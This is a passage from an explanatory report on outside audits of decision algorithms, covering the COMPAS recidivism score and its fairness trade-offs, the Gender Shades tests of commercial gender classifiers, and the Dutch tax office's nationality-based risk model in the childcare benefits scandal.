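Suppose a group has N members and a share p of them reoffend. The number correctly flagged is (1 − FNR) × pN, where FNR is the false negative rate. By the definition of positive predictive value (PPV), there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly flagged for each person correctly flagged. Multiplying these two gives the number wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

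FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts fit the formula, as they must.

| Term | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1,901/1,795 = 1.06 | 966/1,488 = 0.65 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805/1,369 = 0.59 | 349/505 = 0.69 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369/1,901 = 0.72 | 505/966 = 0.52 |
| FPR (the product) | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The first row depends only on the share of each group that had a new arrest, which was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. The developer cannot change that share. If the other two rows had been the same for both groups, with the PPV of 61.4 per cent and the FNR of 37.4 per cent that ProPublica found for all defendants together, the false positive rates would still have been 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for White defendants. About three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica reported would remain.

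The false positive rates can be made equal, but only by making the score unequal in another way. If the error rates for Black defendants had matched those for White defendants, 70 per cent of Black defendants with a higher-risk score would have reoffended, against 59 per cent of White defendants with one. The same label would then have understated the risk of Black defendants relative to White ones. Alternatively, a developer could keep the share of flagged defendants who reoffend (the PPV) at the White level and lower the Black false positive rate by flagging fewer Black defendants. Chouldechova calculates that the score would then miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28 per cent it actually missed.

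Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are not reduced to two categories. As Chouldechova summarises it, if a score is calibrated, its average cannot be equal across groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. These conflicts disappear if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the predictions are perfect, but neither was true in Broward County.

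### Which comparison should count?

The mathematics makes a choice necessary but doesn't determine which choice is right. It seems essential for a judge acting on a score that a 7 means the same risk for every defendant. But a defendant who would not have reoffended can object that the chance of a mistaken high score depended on race. Chouldechova shows that if everyone with a higher-risk score gets a longer penalty, Black non-reoffenders get a longer average penalty than White ones, and the difference is the added length multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a hypothetical 10 extra days in jail, the 21-point gap would make that difference about two days.

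Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be best to accept some difference in positive predictive value between groups, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. But a court that used different cutoffs would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which is close to the ordinary meaning of disparate treatment.

There is less evidence about how judges used the scores. In Broward County, ProPublica found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial, and that may be because people with high scores are also poorer and less able to pay for their release. The judge who oversaw most release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Using the same data, the economist Bo Cowgill found in a 2018 working paper that crossing from one risk category to the next affected detention. This is better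 evidence than the correlation, because people just above and just below a cutoff should otherwise be much alike.

The phrase "biased against blacks" in the subtitle of ProPublica's article fairly describes the unequal false positive rates but is misleading about what the score means. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated higher risk, but the data do not show that COMPAS overstated Black defendants' chance of a new arrest.

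### How well did the criticisms hold up?

Flores and colleagues also said that ProPublica had mistaken higher average scores for bias and had ignored accepted standards in educational and psychological testing for checking whether a score predicts equally well for each group. They added that ProPublica had interpreted a result with a p-value of 0.0578 as a real racial difference, although it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even in a sample of more than 10,000. This last criticism is sound, but the error rates do not depend on that result.

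They also disliked merging medium and high scores. When they counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White defendants, but the ratio between the two rates rose from about two to almost three. ProPublica had found similar rates of 16 and 5 per cent.

Another complaint was that Northpointe had developed these scales for people under supervision after a conviction, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This seems a better criticism of Broward County, which was giving judges the scores before trial, than of the journalists. An audit of a system in use should test it on the people it is used on.

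Flores and colleagues worried most that ProPublica's article would push courts back towards unaided professional judgement. They cited decades of research in which statistical tools predicted reoffending more accurately. ProPublica did not compare COMPAS with judges' own predictions, so its figures do not show whether defendants would be better off without the tool.

### How much does age explain?

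Younger people reoffend more often, and the Black defendants in Broward County were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for White defendants. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's regression handled age badly and so attributed an effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues first examined how COMPAS uses age. If the equation in Northpointe's guide were right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, since the people with those scores would have nothing in their record to raise them. Instead, the lowest scores dropped quickly with age until about 33, more slowly until about 50, and more slowly still after that. Northpointe replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners. The researchers took this reply as a sign that they were probably right.

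They then subtracted the estimated effect of age from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to the model barely helped, reducing the typical error of their most accurate method from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. However, they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses.

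Their criticism of the regression is partly mistaken. They write that ProPublica treated the effect of age as a straight line, but its published model sorts people into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because the model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If Black defendants within that band were younger, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race. The 45 per cent figure is therefore less reliable than the error rates. In Chouldechova's regression, which was limited to people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, or 1.7 times after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and charge. That model uses a straight line for age, so the full objection applies to it.

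Rudin and colleagues also tested a very simple rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. It produced racial gaps of about 10 percentage points in both the false positive and false negative rates, roughly half the size of the gaps for COMPAS. If gaps in error rates make COMPAS biased, they make this rule biased too, to a lesser degree. Because the rule is public, people can at least argue about whether using age is fair.

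### The mistake that both sides missed

In its technical response, ProPublica admitted one small error, overlapping time periods in the records of four people out of 10,985. A much larger error went unnoticed for three years, until Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the number of people in the two-year file by score date.

The records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica rightly removed the people in this group who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. This left 998 reoffenders in the data who should have been removed, and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Removing them changes some of the results but barely affects others.

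| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake cannot change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the mistake did not affect those people. It hardly changes the false negative rates, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. The two ideas of fairness also still conflict, because the groups still reoffend at different rates.

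The correction makes COMPAS look less useful for everyone. In the corrected data, 48 per cent of people with a higher-risk score had no new arrest within two years, compared with 39 per cent in the original file. Northpointe had used the same file in its defence and missed the error, as had Flores and colleagues.

### An arrest is not the same as a crime

In all these figures, a new arrest counts as reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Some people counted as non-reoffenders must have committed crimes without getting caught.

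This matters most if the police catch one group more often than the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 per cent of each group reoffend, and that the police arrest 86 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 66 per cent of the White ones. The recorded rates would be about 52 and 40 per cent, close to those in ProPublica's file, even though the groups behaved identically. A score that accurately predicted arrests would then overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending relative to White defendants', and Northpointe's defence would fail. The Broward data do not show that this happened, but they cannot rule it out.

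ProPublica had no second measure of crime to check arrests against, whereas the researchers who tested the health score could check cost against diagnoses and laboratory results. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) says valid proxies for offending are notoriously difficult to obtain, so better access to COMPAS would not have solved this problem.

### What publishing the data made possible

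ProPublica put its data and calculations online, and nearly every correction described above came from people who downloaded that material. Rudin and colleagues write that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because the data and code were public. They could not check Northpointe's own studies in the same way. Others used the data to study new questions. For example, *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compared the score's performance for Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants.

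The public file became a standard test for new methods in algorithmic fairness research, and many researchers used it without checking it closely. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (October 2026) still uses data on 5,278 defendants, about 47 per cent of whom reoffended. Flores and colleagues reported the same figures in 2016, which suggests that the paper does not apply Barenstein's correction.

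Publication also compromised people's privacy. The hospital researchers released only synthetic patient records, whereas ProPublica released data on real people and printed some of their names and photographs in its article. Rudin and colleagues find it ironic that the public can look up these people's criminal records but not the calculation that courts used to judge them.

That secrecy can harm individuals in ways a statistical audit does not reveal. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after an error in the information behind his COMPAS score. He found the error but could not show that it had changed his score, because he could not see how the program weighed it. They argue that courts need not accept such secrecy, because simple public rules based on age and past offences predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. One such rule predicts a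 new arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, for men aged 19 or 20, and for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences. A defendant could check this rule by hand, though Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using it.

Courts kept using COMPAS after the investigation. Later in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to its use in sentencing, emphasising that the score was only advisory. The court required reports containing the score to include a warning to judges about its limitations, including that its weights were secret. In 2020 Northpointe's representatives wrote of agencies using the company's instruments, and Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. It is unclear how many courts use COMPAS in 2026.

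## How did a purpose-built set of photographs reveal errors in commercial face analysis?

To check the health score and COMPAS, investigators needed records of what later happened to people. Gender classification software, which estimates from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman, is easier to check because the right answer exists from the start. In 2017 several companies were selling it through an application programming interface (API), which let a customer's program send a photograph to the company's program and get back "male" or "female". Anyone with an account therefore had black-box access, as people now have to chatbots, although terms of service can forbid using it for testing.

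As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini was building an art installation that used a commercial face-analysis program to follow viewers' head movements. A chance failure of the tracking prompted her to investigate such programs, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Buolamwini (2019) recalled that face-analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

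### Why the existing test sets hid failures

One person's experience could not show how often such products failed, or for whom. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, and found no accuracy figures for existing gender-classification tests in the developers' documentation.

Existing public test sets contained few dark-skinned people. One author labelled the skin type of each person in two of them. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, 79.6 per cent were lighter-skinned. In Adience, a set of 2,194 people made for gender classification, 86.2 per cent were. Only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women, so a product could have misclassified all of them and still scored 95.6 per cent.

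### How the researchers built their own

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments and called the set the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Politicians were suitable subjects because their identities are public and governments post their photographs under permissive licences. The researchers wanted similar numbers of men and women, so they picked countries that ranked high for women's share of seats. They chose three African and three northern European countries to get a wide range of skin types.

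| Country | People | Women | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 437 | 41.4% | 79.2% |
| Senegal | 149 | 43.0% | 100% |
| Rwanda | 75 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Sweden | 349 | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 42.6% | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 47.6% | 0% |

The researchers sorted people by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification from dermatology. Three people, including both authors, labelled every portrait, and a surgical dermatologist then decided the final skin types. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Someone judging skin from a photograph can easily be one type out, but with only two broad groups, most such errors don't change which group a person is in.

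A product's gender label counted as correct if it matched how the politician presented in public, judged from the name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph. The companies did not document whether their products were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. Since the products offered only two labels, the test could not measure how they treated people who fit neither.

Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, so she was not strictly an outsider to one of the three developers. But the test required only what an ordinary customer could get.

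### How a good average concealed a 34.7 per cent error rate

The researchers ran the portraits through all three products in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of people whose gender each product got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
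| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value, but its other numbers show that they are shares of the people in each group.)

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the set but accounted for at least 61 per cent of each product's errors. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's product misclassified 20.3 per cent of all women and 22.4 per cent of all darker-skinned people, but 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

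An overall error rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the test set. The calculation below applies IBM's group rates first to the parliamentarians and then to a set with the same mix of people as IJB-A.

| Group | IBM's error rate | Share of parliamentarians | Adds to overall error | Share of IJB-A | Adds to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 21.3% | 7.39 | 4.4% | 1.53 |
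| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 25.0% | 3.00 | 16.0% | 1.92 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 23.3% | 1.65 | 20.2% | 1.43 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 30.3% | 0.09 | 59.4% | 0.18 |
| Everyone | | | 12.1% | | 5.1% |

IBM could have advertised 95 per cent accuracy on a test set with IJB-A's mix of faces, even though its product misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Accuracy on IJB-A itself would probably have been lower for everyone, because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits do.

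The set included only about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could have moved the 34.7 per cent figure by roughly six percentage points either way, which is small compared with the gap between groups.

A more serious worry is that nearly all the lighter-skinned people were European, and the European portraits tended to be sharper, so photographic quality might have caused the gap in error rates. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose portraits included both skin types and had the most consistent pose and lighting. IBM's product misclassified 33.1 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and none of the lighter-skinned women. Microsoft's misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, but a product with a one-in-three error rate would almost never classify all 27 correctly.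 Differences between the countries' photographs therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

### Did naming the companies make them fix their products?

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a copy of their paper that left out the companies' names. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about 190 days.

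In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not. Amazon was promoting its Rekognition service to police, and Kairos was a small firm whose founder had responded publicly to the first study.

| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
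|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

All three original companies had improved most on darker-skinned women, and their overall accuracy had risen too. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but on darker-skinned women they did about as badly as the others had a year earlier. VentureBeat reported that Amazon's product labelled 19 per cent of all women as men.

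There is good evidence that naming companies in the study had some effect on whether they repaired their products. IBM and Microsoft both cited the study when they announced their updates, and the largest gains came where it had found the largest errors. But comparing them with Amazon and Kairos can't establish that naming caused the repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well, from a worse starting point. The researchers also picked the companies for particular reasons and not at random.

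Even if the audit caused the repairs, publicity may not have been the reason. The three companies received a private warning and detailed results as well as bad press, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. IBM released its new version only two weeks after the first press report, so its engineers had presumably started work before then.

The companies might also have tuned their products to this particular test. The researchers had not shared the portraits, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. Ruling this out would require testing the products on a new set of faces.

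The repairs raised a problem of consent that error rates do not measure. An IBM representative told reporters that the company's "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini had informed a new database of a million varied faces, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). IBM took the photographs from the sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to have them used in face-recognition research.

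### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rejected the 2019 results the day after they appeared. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he called the paper misleading for three main reasons:

- It tested facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as gender or a smile, and drew conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. AWS uses different technology and training data for each.
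- It did not report a confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each result a confidence score, and AWS told police to use face matches only at 99 per cent or above.
- It tested an old version. AWS had made a significant update in November 2018, after the retest.

Wood also reported two tests that AWS had run itself. The first classified gender in more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnicities. The second compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and produced no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold.

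The distinction between analysis and recognition is sound, because an error rate for gender classification does not measure errors in identifying suspects. ITIF (2019), a technology-policy think tank, likewise complained that nearly all the press coverage confused the two. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). As an example of how police can use facial analysis directly, her testimony cited a press investigation which found that IBM had equipped New York's police to search video for people by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair.

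The objection about confidence is harder to judge, because a threshold changes which results count. IBM tested its updated product on its own copy of the test and announced an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0 per cent. IBM counted only results with confidence above 99 per cent, whereas the researchers accepted whichever label scored higher. Both figures can be right, but IBM's leaves out everyone whose result did not pass the threshold. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would therefore have excluded more darker-skinned women, leaving many of them with no usable answer instead of a wrong one. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share of each group left without a result.

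The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had a similar argument with Amazon after testing Rekognition's face matching at its default confidence threshold of 80 per cent. The product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon answered that police should use 99 per cent, and the ACLU replied that a product with such inaccurate defaults and so little guidance was dangerous. A test at the default threshold measures what customers get if they leave it unchanged, and some customers seem to have done this. A sheriff's office in Washington County that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold, Biometric Update reported.

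Wood was right that the retest used an old version, but any test of a frequently updated product will soon be out of date. His figures are hard to assess because AWS's post did not give error rates for each group or the number of missed matches. AWS also grouped people by ethnicity. Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided such labels because an "African American" group can consist mostly of people with lighter skin.

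### What larger government tests found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition itself, on a far larger scale. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government files. A false positive in these tests occurs when an algorithm treats photographs of two different people as showing the same person.

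In one-to-one matching, the kind used to unlock a phone, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and White faces. In searches of 1.6 million police mugshots, African American women had the highest false positive rates, though not with every algorithm.

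Amazon was right that gender classification and face recognition need separate tests, but tests of recognition also found large demographic gaps. Those tests did not cover Rekognition's gender classification or confirm the numbers from the parliamentary portraits.

NIST keeps its photographs private, so developers cannot easily tune their algorithms to them. But NIST depends on developers' cooperation, because it tests the algorithms they choose to submit, not the products customers buy. AWS said in 2019 that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside AWS's cloud. Buolamwini and Raji could still test the product through the same interface as any customer.

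NIST still updates its results. In the tables behind NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, every algorithm has a threshold that produces about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. Gaps therefore remain even at a strict setting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published in 2026, analysed these figures:

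- Among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.
- With the best algorithm, it was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. About one comparison in 50 gave a false match for the women, against one in 15,000 for the men.

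The 358-fold gap is the less reliable figure, since it compares the extremes of many small groups. Cameras and lighting may also differ between countries, and a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The report includes an estimate from the chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company, who said the racial gap in practice was nearer 1.5-fold. It gives no data to support his estimate, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that ratios from visa-style portraits hold everywhere.

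More recent slides by NIST's Patrick Grother also show error rates that differ between demographic groups. The slides, from a June talk titled *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), list demographics among the remaining caveats to the technology's accuracy. Among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm had about a 1 in 24,000 chance of falsely matching two different men born in Poland, and about a 1 in 1,550 chance for two born in Ghana, at the same threshold.

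Better accuracy has not automatically closed these gaps. The Federation's study covered eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the ratios between regions, sexes and age groups. SenseTime's had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. False matches became rarer overall, which may be enough for unlocking a phone. But a police search compares one face with very many others, so even a low error rate can put innocent people on the list of candidates.

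### Errors on a test are not injuries to people

Tests on the parliamentarians' portraits showed that the products failed some groups far more often than others, but not who was using the products, for what decisions, or what happened to the people concerned. The parliamentarians themselves lost nothing when a product guessed wrong. The retest also left out photographs in which a product found no face, so it would not have counted the kind of failure that Buolamwini experienced.

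Evidence of harm has come from individual cases. The Federation of American Scientists reports that by March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police then steered the victim towards identifying him. A lower error rate might have spared Gatlin, but so might a properly run identification or a rule against searching with such a poor image. An accurate product can also do harm, and Biometric Update reports that Buolamwini began her reply to Amazon by raising the potential for mass surveillance.

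The test could not show what caused the errors either. Buolamwini and Gebru thought darker skin might not be the whole cause, because it may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the products' training data. Cameras may also have contributed, since their default settings often expose lighter skin better. Microsoft later improved its results for darker-skinned women by balancing its datasets, which suggests that data mattered. Outsiders could measure that improvement through the API, but they could not see which photographs Microsoft had added or what else it had changed.

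## Why did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal take years to surface, and what part did the algorithm play?

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can get a state benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, and about 583,000 households received it in 2020. The tax office pays the benefit and claims it back if it decides a family was not entitled to it. During the 2010s, its officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Many had to repay money they did not have, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

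The tax office also used an algorithm to pick out applications for checking. It developed and deployed the algorithm itself, so there was no separate deployer, such as a hospital or county clerk, from which an outsider could request the scores. The fullest account of the algorithm is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020 after a three-year investigation.

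The authority traces the trouble partly to how the benefit works. The tax office pays it in advance, within eight weeks of an application and usually before anyone has checked the details. If it finds a mistake later, the parent has to pay the money back, often long after spending it. Politicians chose this design, and from 2011 they pushed for a harder line on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The gang gave them some of the money, took them back to Bulgaria and kept the rest.

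### From parents' appeals to the fall of a government

Parents were the first to notice something wrong, but each saw only their own case. Officials asked them for more evidence, and often didn't answer when parents asked what was missing or incorrect. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented a number of parents who had used the same childminding agency. By comparing their files, she could see that the tax office had stopped the benefits of a whole group of clients.

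For years, the highest administrative court accepted that the law required the tax office to reclaim the entire benefit even after a small shortfall in what the parent had paid, so parents could lose in court even if they proved that the mistake was trivial. The court abandoned that reading only in October 2019.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, reported that the tax office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then pursued the story through leaks and document requests. Members of parliament, notably Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned ministers. By 2019 the affair was prominent in the press and parliament, and an official advisory committee later concluded that the tax office had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and crossed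 them.

Parliament appointed its own committee of inquiry in July 2020. That December the committee called the injustice to parents unprecedented, and in January 2021 the entire cabinet resigned.

Most of this happened without anyone outside the government knowing how the algorithm worked. Parents and journalists could establish that the tax office was ruining innocent families by looking at letters, debts and internal papers. Amnesty International dates the first official confirmation that the algorithm used nationality to the data protection authority's report of July 2020, seven years after the tax office introduced it. (The authority itself cites an earlier finding to the same effect by the central government's auditors.)

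### A false answer that lasted 21 months

In April 2017, an informant told the data protection authority that the tax office was recording the second nationalities of Dutch applicants in spreadsheets. The informant also suspected that applicants without Dutch nationality faced more checks. The authority received a similar tip in July.

On 18 July 2017, the tax office's director-general replied to the authority that the office held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were wrong, but the director of the benefits division did not tell the authority until April 2019 that they had been incorrect or incomplete.

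Part of the evidence against the first statement came from another watchdog, the Ombudsman. In February 2018 it opened a second inquiry, into the risk profiles that the tax office used to select applications, and received documents about them. The Ombudsman dropped the inquiry that December, but the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained the same documents. It reports learning from them that second nationalities were still in the benefits system.

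In the same correspondence, the tax office assured the Ombudsman that it did not select applications because of a second nationality or a migration background. That was true of the algorithm, but a reader could easily conclude that nationality played no part at all. In fact, the algorithm was using, or had recently used, whether the applicant was Dutch.

The authority used its compulsory powers to investigate, making four written demands for information and documents. On 25 April 2019 its investigators went to the benefits division's office in Utrecht, demanded documents, questioned the director and current and former staff, and looked at the computer systems. On one screen they found a person registered as both Dutch and Turkish, although the system was not supposed to hold such data. They made a second visit, in The Hague, in January 2020.

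The documents the authority obtained included eight scorecards, from March 2016 to April 2019, which listed the factors in the algorithm and the points for each. None of the outsiders who tested the health score or COMPAS had anything comparable from the developer. The authority got the scorecards because it could compel the tax office to hand them over, but its investigation had started with a tip, and a false reply had delayed it for 21 months.

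### How the risk model worked

The tax office called its algorithm the risk classification model and had used it since 2013. The director said its purpose was to catch errors before payment, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year. That is a sensible aim for a benefit paid in advance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes the process in these steps:

1. Staff trained the model on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect.
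2. Training produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and a number of points for each.
3. Every month the model scored all new applications and changes to existing ones. The result was a risk score between 0 and 1, and the more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it was.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check. The other draft decisions could go through automatically.

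The tax office gave the Ombudsman a slightly different account of the last step. It said staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then the highest-scoring ones below that.

The official who received a case could not see which indicators had produced the score. They might ask the parent for documents and hold up payment in the meantime, but they could not explain why the tax office had picked that family. Parents did not know that an algorithm had scored them. Data protection law gave them little help because its right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic covers only fully automated decisions, as Amnesty International points out.

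### Dutch or not Dutch

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The scorecards and training results show that the model classed anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other nationality they held. It therefore did not target people with dual nationality, contrary to what accounts of the scandal often state. It treated everyone without a Dutch passport as non-Dutch and did not distinguish between, say, Germans and Ghanaians.

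The authority could document the use of this indicator from March 2016 until October 2018. The tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had kept no records of the earlier training, so the authority would not confirm the longer period. The indicator dropped out when the model was retrained, because it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax office put this down to better public information and a better application form, which it said had reduced incorrect applications.

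It is less clear how much the indicator mattered. The director said that being non-Dutch raised the risk score but was never enough on its own to produce a high one. The authority published the relevant lines of the May 2018 scorecard, which assign 8 points to one set of codes and −1 to another. Without a key to the codes, or the points for the other indicators, readers cannot work out how many people the model selected because they were foreign.

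According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority's later decision to fine the finance minister, the tax office included the indicator because of what earlier checks had found. This may have built an old bias into the model. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 5 per cent of each group make a mistake. If officials check 100 Dutch and 400 non-Dutch applications, they will find about 5 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 20 among the non-Dutch. A model trained to treat every unchecked application as correct would learn that non-Dutch parents are four times as likely to make mistakes, while a model trained only on the checked applications would find the same 5 per cent rate in both groups. The authority's findings do not establish which training method is closer to what the tax office did.

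The authority could find a breach of the law without settling that question. Nationality has some bearing on who can receive the benefit, because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully. But an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality qualifies, as does someone from outside the EU with a valid residence permit, provided they meet the other conditions. The model raised these people's scores just as it raised the scores of applicants with no right to the benefit, so citizenship was a poor proxy for entitlement. The tax office could have used a better one, a single indicator of whether the applicant was Dutch, a registered EU citizen or the holder of a valid permit.

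Since a less intrusive option existed, the authority held that using citizenship in this way was unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also found the practice discriminatory, on a test with four parts:

- The two groups were comparable, since both consisted of people applying for the same benefit.
- The model distinguished between them.
- The distinction put one group at a disadvantage, namely a higher chance of a manual check.
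- The tax office had no reasonable and objective justification for it.

The scorecards showed the model treating people differently by citizenship, and the tax office bore the burden of justifying this. The authority therefore had a much easier task than the researchers and journalists in the earlier cases. It did not have to compare error rates or find out what later happened to the applicants. Because it skipped those steps, its finding does not measure the damage. Journalists later got further with a welfare-fraud model from Rotterdam, which they could run themselves.

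### Investigations that officials ran by hand

Dual nationality did matter elsewhere in the tax office, which set up a team in 2013 to look for organised fraud. The team mostly followed up suspicions about childcare providers. The police or a municipal health service might report a childminder whose hours did not add up, for example, or officials might look into a series of logins for different people from one internet address. They then searched a database for the parents connected with the case. The standard search covered every nationality on record, including the second nationality of Dutch citizens.

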